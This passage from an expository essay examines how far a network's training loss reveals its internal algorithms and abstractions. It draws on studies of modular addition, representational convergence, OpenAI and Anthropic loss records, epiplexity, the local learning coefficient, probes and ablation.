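*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. To find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, one can add the two numbers' remainders after division by 3 (0 + 2 = 2) and after division by 4 (1 + 1 = 2). The first sum leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possible answers, and the second leaves 2, 6 and 10, so the answer is 2, the only number in both groups.

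A prime number such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a network can't form these groups exactly. But each of the network's clock hands puts some numbers close together, and a neuron that depends on that hand responds to one set of nearby numbers. Only the right answer scores well on all the hands. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of hands needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they find this growth in both kinds of network. They compare the two methods to computer programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently.

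In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza methods don't differ even in detail. They took one of the original clock networks and analyzed together all the neurons that follow the same hand. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to these neurons, and in those dimensions the inputs formed the pizza method's disc. The neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza method. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure from those with uniform attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

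Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers' embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks keep both angles, which together form the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so they count both shapes as one family. But flattening loses information, since the pair 10 and 4 ends up at the same point as the pair 7 and 1. Whether the networks share a representation therefore depends on whether one ignores the lost information.

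At a coarser level, the solutions agree. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. A low held-out loss on modular addition is good evidence that a network computes the sum, and these studies give reason to expect a circle. The loss can't show whether the network adds angles or takes midpoints. A researcher needs that detail to predict which sums are most likely to go wrong, because a network that relies on one disc will fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

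### Rival accounts of the same networks

Researchers can also disagree about how a network solves a task. Any two successive shuffles of five objects have the same result as one of the 120 possible single shuffles, and researchers have trained networks to predict which one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a table of numbers that describes a rotation or reflection, and multiply the two matrices to combine the shuffles. Angle addition is the special case in which all the matrices are rotations in a plane.

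Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. Each neuron helps rule some sets in or out, and the network's answer is the shuffle that fits all of these constraints.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both observations. In the simplest example, a network can represent four objects as the corners of a tetrahedron, so that every shuffle of the objects is a rotation or reflection that moves the corners. The matrices describe how the whole tetrahedron moves. The groups arise because several different movements take a given corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues extracted such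 a tetrahedron from a trained network's parameters.

They then tested how completely this account explains 100 networks that were trained on shuffles of five objects and gave the right answer for every input. From each network's parameters, they built an idealised version that follows the account exactly. If the right answer leads in the idealised version by more than the two versions' outputs can differ, the real network must also give the right answer. This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. A proof based only on the groups that Stander and colleagues described could not guarantee any accuracy above zero.

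The new account also failed to guarantee any accuracy for roughly half the networks. Many of these networks departed from the account, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that both earlier studies had reported. So networks with perfect accuracy and the same visible signs of an algorithm still worked differently. However, the networks with one type of departure had higher cross-entropy loss and larger parameters than the others.

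### The same picture from orderly and fractured networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that give the same output on every possible input. Each network takes the coordinates of a point in a picture and gives the colour there, so its complete behaviour is a single image. Each neuron's activity across the picture is also an image, which makes it easy to see how the network builds its output.

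One of the networks, which draws a skull, comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked and letting the underlying networks mutate. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers, without changing its computation, and compared it with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Unlike the trained networks, the evolved network was orderly inside, with parts that corresponded to regularities in the picture.

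Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled when things that should be independent affect one another. In a network that draws portraits, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the trees in the background. Kumar and colleagues compare fracture to a program full of copied code, where correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. When they varied individual parameters, the orderly networks produced meaningful variations on the picture much more readily than the disordered ones.

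This is clear evidence that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internals. It is weaker evidence about what large networks learn, because drawing one fixed picture requires hardly any abstraction. A network that draws the left and right halves of the skull separately can still get every pixel right, so missing the symmetry doesn't raise its loss. It would raise the loss if the network had to draw thousands of symmetrical faces it hadn't seen before. The evolved network also had a very different history, since it grew from simpler networks and people selected its ancestors without aiming for a skull. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have similarly disordered internals, and suspect that the disorder does most harm where training data are sparse.

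### Traces of earlier training

Earlier training can shape a network's representations even if later training is identical. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same parameters, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

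Within 10,000 steps of this shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs had matched, meaning both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared their representations in two layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.861. In a separate run of five pairs, it was 0.810 after 50,000 steps, so the difference in representations remained after five times as much shared training. A difference also appeared when the two early phases used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other.

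The networks behaved less alike than their accuracy suggests. Matched pairs gave different answers for 3.1% of the digits. After 10,000 steps, the networks had error rates of about 1.4% and 1.5% but disagreed on 2.7% of digits, so they must have made mostly different mistakes. Because Mutlu matched the networks on accuracy, not loss, the study doesn't show how much two networks with equal loss would differ.

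Mutlu trained new linear probes on the frozen representations to test whether either history had left a network with less information about the digits. With 500 examples of each digit, the probes' average accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points between the two histories. With 50 examples, it differed by 0.58 points in favour of the networks that had started with 0–4. Given enough examples, the probes could recover the information about equally well from both groups of networks, although it was arranged differently in each.

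### How the measure affects the verdict

A shortfall of 0.139 may sound like a substantial difference, but a simple stretch can produce one of that size. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated directions with equal variation, and a second network has the same representation with one direction doubled. The CKA between them is

(2² + 1²) / (√2 × √(2⁴ + 1⁴)) = 0.857

which is a shortfall of 0.143. The mean canonical correlation is still 1, because one representation is a linear transformation of the other, and a linear probe could read exactly the same things from both. Mutlu's networks can't differ only by a stretch, since they make different predictions, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the difference is more than this.

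Researchers disagree about which measure is right. Nielsen and colleagues favour measures that ignore linear changes that leave a network's outputs the same. They report that others want to ignore only rotations and changes of overall scale, because the relative sizes of different directions affect what a network will learn next. A researcher can reasonably ignore these relative sizes when testing whether a network encodes a concept, but probably not when planning to train it on a new task with few examples.

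None of these measures compares algorithms. The theorem about equal outputs allows two networks to compute linearly equivalent final embeddings in quite different ways. Conversely, if McCracken and colleagues are right, networks can follow the same abstract algorithm with representations of different shapes.

### Evidence that networks converge

Most of the differences found so far come from small networks, deliberate sabotage or narrow tasks. Larger networks with broader training may differ less internally. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different widths on an artificial classification task, and the wider ones had more similar outputs and representations.

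*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that this is a general trend, and that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The main argument is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns the geometry of whole representations more than particular concepts.

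Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption with a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models with lower loss on ordinary text overlapped more with vision models. This is some of the best evidence that a falling loss comes with more than better word statistics, since the vision models provide an independent standard. With roughly a thousand pictures, chance would give an overlap of about 0.01. The measured overlap was far higher, but it reached at most about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was mainly noise.

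In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. They trained the translation to produce embeddings that looked typical of the second model and that returned to their starting points when translated back. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This could not have worked unless the two models' embeddings shared some structure. That structure may come partly from similar data and training, since all the models learned from large amounts of human text.

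Kumar and colleagues call the Platonic hypothesis a form of representational optimism, the expectation that better performance brings better representations. Their skull networks don't refute the hypothesis, because convergence is supposed to come from many tasks and these networks had only one, producing a single picture. But translation between embeddings doesn't remove their concern either, because two large networks could arrange texts in the same way and both be fractured inside.

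Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenge the measurements more directly in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that similarity scores tend to rise with a network's width and depth even without any real increase in agreement. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores obtained after shuffling which inputs were paired. Measures of overall geometry then showed little sign of convergence. Vision and language models still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. This suggests that both kinds of model put lorries near buses, but it doesn't show that they represent a quantity, such as a lorry's weight, on the same scale or work it out in the same way.

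## What falling loss has predicted in large language models

Nobody can calculate how low a large language model's loss must fall to guarantee that the model has learned a particular abstraction. But developers have years of records of how the loss fell and what each new model could do. These records show how closely loss tracks ability, though they don't identify the abstractions a model has learned.

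### The case for loss as a measure of ability

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities come mainly from better prediction. In his simplified account, a developer first trains a base model to predict a very large body of data (pretraining), then uses prompts and further training to bring out abilities the base model already has. OpenAI tracks pretraining by measuring each base model's held-out loss on OpenAI's own code.

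The table lists three of these losses, each with its perplexity and the typical probability of the correct token. That probability is e raised to minus the loss, assuming the loss is in nats.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.40 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
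| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.47 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The typical probability rose by only about ten percentage points, while the models went from holding a conversation to answering questions that mathematicians had long thought about. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the results came, so the change can't be explained by OpenAI suddenly deciding to try such problems.

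The table shows loss on code, but the most striking new ability was in mathematics. If OpenAI had measured loss on mathematical papers instead, a fall might have meant only that the newer models had trained on more mathematics. Improvement in both code and mathematics suggests that the models gained something useful for both, although OpenAI could also have improved the two separately.

Loss on code is a guide to a model's general abilities only if the model trained on enough code. Pachocki notes that it would be a poor guide for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Older datasets suit those two models better. GPT-2 set a record for low perplexity on such datasets and was arguably the first model to consistently write coherent paragraphs.

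Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the table matches them after the fact. Pachocki acknowledges this, and expects more major abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be. For the three-bit blocks, by contrast, one can calculate before training any network which loss requires the XOR rule.

The unknown floor also makes the numbers hard to interpret. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of GPT-4's avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, it removed 25%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor and each small improvement to bring a larger increase in intelligence. Branwen makes a similar argument about the last bits.

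### A sudden acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026 than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

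The loss fell unevenly during the slow period. At 0.022 a year, it would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. The ratio of 7.1 therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had made little lasting progress by this measure.

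That history suggests an ordinary explanation for the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. The company would also have had spare computing power for larger runs. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time to scale up further. gw offers this as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as an established fact.

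OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automated research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

Toby Ord worries instead that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data. In a small dataset, a few kinds of token can have a large effect on the average. If average loss falls by 0.15 nats, it could have fallen by 0.15 nats on every token, or by 3 nats on 5% of tokens and not at all on the rest. The second could happen if newer models had learned a programming style that happens to be common in the test files.

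Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. Suppose a file of 1,000 bytes has a total loss of 227.5 nats. The loss per token is 0.91 if the old tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and about 0.95 if the new one splits it into 240, although the model predicts the file just as well.

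If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for it, the graph understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the later acceleration would be less extreme than it looks. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't explain why the loss fell so quickly among the 2026 models.

Dividing by bytes avoids the problem. In the example, the loss is 0.33 bits per byte with either tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests that companies may need this unit to compare their models. Microsoft didn't need it for its first comparison, because MAI-2 Base has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. According to Suleyman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, MAI-2 Base's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

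This pair could be a useful test because two companies independently reached a similar loss on code. If the two base models did equally well on a wide range of tasks after the same further training, that would suggest loss predicts ability well even across companies. If one were much better at mathematics, the loss on code would not have reflected the difference.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

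The strongest evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of ability comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining. In this stage, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage has no effect on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss.

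Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability but only 0.002 nats in loss. Among GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but a lower score than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

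Loss may still matter despite these figures. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is fairer, because neither had the large-scale reinforcement learning that turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it fits Pachocki's view that better pretraining makes models more capable.

Kaplan holds a similar view, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's data also include a case where loss and ability improved together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a significantly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

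Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The inference from loss to abstraction also works in only one direction. But Kaplan's lower bound is a pattern in the models built so far, whereas a loss threshold for an abstraction has to hold for every network of a given kind, including ones that nobody has trained.

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 also has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might have brought out knowledge that the base model already had, as Pachocki's account suggests, or it might have taught o3 something new. The first would resemble what happened in the Pythia models, which encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before their outputs reflected it. We can't tell which explanation is right from pretraining loss, because it describes the model before reinforcement learning.

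### Written and unwritten reasoning

Much of reasoning models' ability comes from chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that chain of thought greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. This is because perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a fixed text, and the model can't write intermediate steps between tokens.

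Suppose the test text contains "17 × 24 = 408". When the model reaches the equals sign, it has to predict the start of the answer immediately. If the model can multiply only by writing out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can't use that method here, because those steps aren't in the text. A model that can do the whole calculation internally will have a lower loss. Pretraining therefore favors internal reasoning wherever it improves the next prediction.

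According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning internally, without showing it in the chain of thought. This ability connects loss more closely to a model's internals than a general capability score does. If a model correctly answers a new problem that takes several steps without writing any down, it must have done some equivalent computation internally, but the answer doesn't show which one. To calculate 17 × 24 = 408, a model could add 340 and 68, subtract 17 from 17 × 25, or combine several rough estimates with a rule for the last digit.

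### When loss is a good guide to ability

All these comparisons between released models share a weakness. As Mowshowitz says, almost everything about AI models improves over time, so loss and mathematical ability could be closely correlated even if one had little effect on the other. Newer models also have better data and more reinforcement learning. To separate these influences, researchers need to train models that differ in known ways.

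In the simplest experiments, where models share the same training text, tokenizer and architecture, loss predicts task performance very well. Models with equal loss perform about equally well on a range of tasks, even if one is large and trained briefly and another is small and trained for longer. On some tasks, all the models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, and then they start to improve. Researchers therefore often get more stable forecasts of task performance from loss than from model size or training compute.

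Results from 2026 are more mixed. In one set of experiments, training runs of many kinds fell on a single curve when ability was plotted against loss. In others, a lower loss came with equal or worse results on later tasks. This happened when researchers changed the weight decay, the data mixture, or a network's depth and normalisation (the rescaling of activity between its layers), and also with models trained on chemical data.

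The training data are probably the most important difference between the cases. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another dataset or task. Plotted against each other, the two losses follow a regular trend across models. The pretraining data determined that trend, while model size, tokenizer, optimizer settings and even large differences in architecture had much less effect.

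A simple average shows why. Suppose a held-out dataset is 90% web text and 10% mathematics, and two models have trained on different mixtures.

| Model | Loss on web text | Loss on mathematics | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on more mathematics | 2.60 | 1.50 | 2.49 |
| Trained on more web text | 2.55 | 1.95 | 2.49 |

The two models have the same average loss, but the first is far better at predicting mathematics. If both had trained on the same mixture, they would probably have learned web text and mathematics in similar proportions, so the average would be a better guide to the loss on each kind of text.

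The same reasoning explains how a developer could game the measure, a risk that IT之家 says Kaplan raised. A company could lower its loss on OpenAI's test by adding more code like OpenAI's to the training data, without making its models better at much else. The loss would still measure how well the model predicts that code, but it would no longer indicate other abilities as it did before.

A different problem is that the training task may not require what a later task needs. Chemists, for example, can write a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, with rules for rings and branches. A model can get better at predicting the next symbol by learning these rules and the most common fragments. More training on the notation may not help it much in predicting whether a molecule dissolves in water.

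Weight decay, depth and normalisation can matter even when the data stay the same, because they affect which of several solutions training finds. Solutions with the same loss can differ in how useful they are for later tasks, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A developer who chooses the weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss may therefore not get the best model after fine-tuning.

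Loss is thus most reliable for comparing models from the same series, trained on similar data in similar ways and tested on tasks that resemble their training. OpenAI's record only partly meets these conditions, since its models span more than three years of changes in data and methods. Microsoft's comparison uses the same test data and tokenizer, but the two companies may have used quite different training data.

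### From greater ability to a particular abstraction

Even if loss predicted ability perfectly, it would not show what a model has learned. None of these studies shows that a more able model has learned a particular abstraction. A capability score combines many tests, so a model can gain ten points by learning new concepts, remembering more facts or making fewer careless mistakes.

When a model makes fewer mistakes per step, it can appear to have gained a new ability. Suppose a proof has 500 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with a probability of 0.99. If the errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it completes the proof 0.7% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.999, it completes the proof 61% of the time. If each step were a single token, and the model assigned that probability to the correct token, the average loss on those tokens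 would fall by only 0.009 nats.

In this example, the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding without learning any new kind of step. Real models can check their work and try again, so the numbers would differ, but a small gain in reliability can still have a large effect on how often they complete long tasks. The results at a loss of 0.76 could reflect new mathematical abstractions, more reliable use of old ones, or both.

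A model that solves an open problem can't have memorised the solution, so a correct proof is much stronger evidence of general mathematical skill than a high score on questions whose answers are online. But mathematicians often find several proofs of the same theorem that use different concepts, and a model might represent even a familiar proof in an unfamiliar way. To show that the model has learned a specific concept, one would need to show that no model of its kind could have found the proof without that concept, or find the concept in the model's internal activity and show that the model uses it.

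## Testing for a particular abstraction

Researchers can't identify an abstraction from the average loss alone, but they can combine it with other evidence. The least invasive tests use only the network's predictions on well-chosen examples. In other tests, researchers use the record of its training, or read and change its internal activity.

### Examples where the abstraction matters

Suppose a researcher compares two models on the same text, and only one has the earlier rule, which matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 2 nats. The rule changes the average loss by only 0.0002 nats. For unrelated reasons, the difference between the models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, so the researcher needs 25 million tokens for the rule's effect to reach twice the standard error. If the researcher tests only tokens where the rule matters,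 four are enough to meet the same standard, even if the differences there have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and a few dozen would leave little doubt.

Finzi and colleagues showed a network part of a random row of 32 cells and trained it to predict the whole row after four steps of rule 30, which resembles rule 54 but produces much less predictable patterns. They left the visible starting cells out of the loss because those were random. If 4 cells are hidden, there are 16 possible starting rows, so the lowest possible loss on the final row is 4 bits in total, compared with 32 bits for guessing. The loss converged to the lowest possible value, though the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. To predict this well, a network has to work out, in effect, which starting rows are still possible as it sees more of the final row. The loss doesn't show whether it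 does so by trying them one at a time.

When a network may have learned a shortcut instead of the abstraction, the most useful test examples are those where the two give different answers. The table shows this for three rules that a language model might use to choose between "is" and "are".

| Opening | Correct verb | Agree with the first noun | Agree with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is |
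| Beside the keys the lamp | is | are | is |
| Beside the keys the lamp by the books | is | are | are |

A model that follows the first-noun rule with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 nats on the second opening, far above the 0.69 nats for guessing. So a loss well above the guessing level is evidence that the model is following a misleading rule, not just failing to learn the right one. BERT scored worse than guessing on many of the HANS sentences, which is the same kind of evidence.

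The main weakness of these tests is that they rule out only the shortcuts someone has thought of. A model could pass all three rows of the table by making the verb agree with the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition. That rule doesn't use the concept of a subject, and it wrongly gives "are" instead of "is" in "What the keys open is a mystery". A failure can also mislead, because the model may encode the right distinction but not use it on oddly worded sentences, as apparently happened with BERT after fine-tuning.

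### The area under the loss curve

Two networks can finish training with the same loss after learning very different amounts. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues proposed in January 2026 and used in the rule 54 experiment, is meant to capture this. It comes from the problem of sending a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a model of the data and then use the model to compress the data, which gives

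total length = length of the model + loss of the model over the whole dataset

with both terms in bits. Among all the models that run within a given limit on computation, one makes this total as short as possible. The length of that model is the epiplexity of the data. The loss that remains is the part that looks random to a predictor with that much computation.

Nobody can search through every possible model, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the length from a training run. Imagine that the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses the first batch using the untrained network, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has all the data and a copy of the trained network. Subtracting what the same data would have cost with the finished network leaves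 an estimate of the length of the network itself:

epiplexity ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss when the token arrived − loss with the final network)

If every batch is fresh, this is the area under the loss curve above its final value. In the following made-up example, each column gives the average loss, in bits per token, over a million tokens.

| Data | 1st million | 2nd million | 3rd million | 4th million | Area (millions of bits) |
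|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices among eight symbols | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A simple pattern with added noise | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Text with many regularities | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

All three networks end with a loss of 3.0 bits per token. The first learned nothing, the second learned one pattern quickly, and the third kept learning throughout training.

The estimate depends on how well the training works. A badly chosen step size would slow the fall in loss and increase the area, even if the network ended up with the same knowledge. Finzi and colleagues therefore tune the training settings to get the shortest total length. They also offer a stricter method, in which a second network trains on text generated by the first and only the divergence between the two networks counts toward the estimate. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically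 gives estimates several times smaller, but it often ranks datasets in a similar order.

A large dataset can contain little structure by this measure. When Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small photographs, the photographs contained the most information in total but had the lowest epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

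The most relevant experiment compared models trained on the same chess games written in two orders, with either the moves or the final position first. A model can work out the final position by simply tracking the moves, but predicting the moves from the position is much harder because the model has to infer how the game could have got there. With enough computation, the position-first models had a higher loss and higher epiplexity than the moves-first models, but the difference vanished with small compute budgets.

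Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on two out-of-distribution tasks. The two kinds did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. But the position-first models, which had the worse training loss, were significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one player was, a task less like their original training.

The proposed explanation is that working backwards forces a model to represent the board in more detail. Another possible explanation is that the position-first models had more practice at reading a position at the start of a text. The puzzles also start from a position, so the equal results on them count somewhat against this second explanation. Neither task directly tests whether a model represents the board in more detail.

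Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not which structure, so higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. A model could learn 3.5 million bits about the rules of chess or about the habits of the players in its training games. To tell which, a researcher would have to test the model on examples where the two lead to different predictions, or examine its internals.

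### The local learning coefficient

Another measure of a network's solution is the local learning coefficient, written λ, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. The theory mostly concerns an idealised learner that gives every setting of the parameters a probability based on how well it fits the data. To compare two solutions, this learner adds up the probability of all the settings near each of them. For n training examples, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the formula

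−ln Z = nL + λ ln n + smaller terms

where L is the average loss at the solution and Z is the total weight of the settings around it, before dividing by the weight of all settings everywhere. The learner prefers solutions with a large Z, so both a high loss and a high λ count against a solution.

Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its best value is 0. If the loss near that point is w², w must stay within 0.01 of 0 to keep the loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to stay within 0.1. The minimum loss is zero in both cases, but λ is ½ in the first and ¼ in the second, because Z shrinks in proportion to n^−½ and n^−¼ respectively. In larger networks, λ is low when the parameters can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss, and the solution is simple in this sense. λ is related to flatness, but unlike the trace of the Hessian, it can distinguish between solutions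 where the curvature is zero.

The formula also shows how a learner can favour a solution with a *higher* loss. Suppose a shortcut's loss is 0.01 nats higher than the intended abstraction's, but its λ is lower by 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, the learner favours the shortcut as long as 0.01n is less than 10 ln n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. With more data, it favours the intended abstraction, because the difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity.

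Gradient descent differs from this idealised learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily find the solutions the theory favours. They report that the theory has still been a useful guide to how structure develops. Studies applying it to small language models found that the models learned pairs of words first, then longer sequences, and then induction and matching nested brackets. The average loss could fall throughout without revealing any of these stages.

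The coefficient has the same limitation as epiplexity, since it summarises a whole solution in a single number. If it rises while the loss is flat, the network has probably replaced a simpler solution with a more complex one, which is worth investigating. But a network that learned to match brackets and one that memorised some song lyrics could have the same λ. The coefficient also depends on the data, so values measured on different datasets aren't directly comparable.

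### Reading activity with a probe

Researchers usually have to look inside a network to find out which structure it has learned. The simplest kind of probe measures how far the network's activity points in a chosen direction. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a researcher averages the activity of three neurons while a network processes various texts about cats, and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activity by its average and adds the results. A text that produces activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.67, while one that produces 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.04, so the first is much more likely to be about cats.

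One reason probes produce false positives is that they have so many numbers to work with. Each of OPEN-1B's layers outputs 2,048 numbers per token, which is generally enough for a linear probe to reproduce any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on 2,049 examples. Testing the probe on fresh examples exposes this memorising.

Testing a probe on new examples doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the abstraction. Suppose a network's activity contains just two input bits, unchanged. A linear probe can get XOR right for at most three of the four possible inputs, but a probe with a hidden layer can get all four right even though the network has computed nothing. Even a linear probe can be misleading on a wider network. If the two bits pass through a few dozen neurons with random, untrained parameters, the neurons almost always spread the four inputs out enough for a linear probe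 to separate them by XOR. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A probe may also detect a feature that only correlates with the abstraction. If the first noun is the subject in 99% of the test sentences, a probe for whether the subject is singular or plural can score 99% on a network that encodes this only for the first noun. As with loss, the remedy is to test on sentences where the first noun and the subject differ in number.

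Even if a network encodes an abstraction, the encoding may have little effect on what the network does. Probes could usually find the current intersection in the Manhattan taxi models, but the models often allowed different onward turns after two routes to the same intersection.

### Removing activity and swapping it

Ablation gives direct evidence about whether a network uses an abstraction, as the restricted and excluded losses did for clock arithmetic. But if two parts can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so ablation can fail to show that they matter. Ablation can also do too much damage. If a neuron's activity always lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received, and they may fail for that reason alone.

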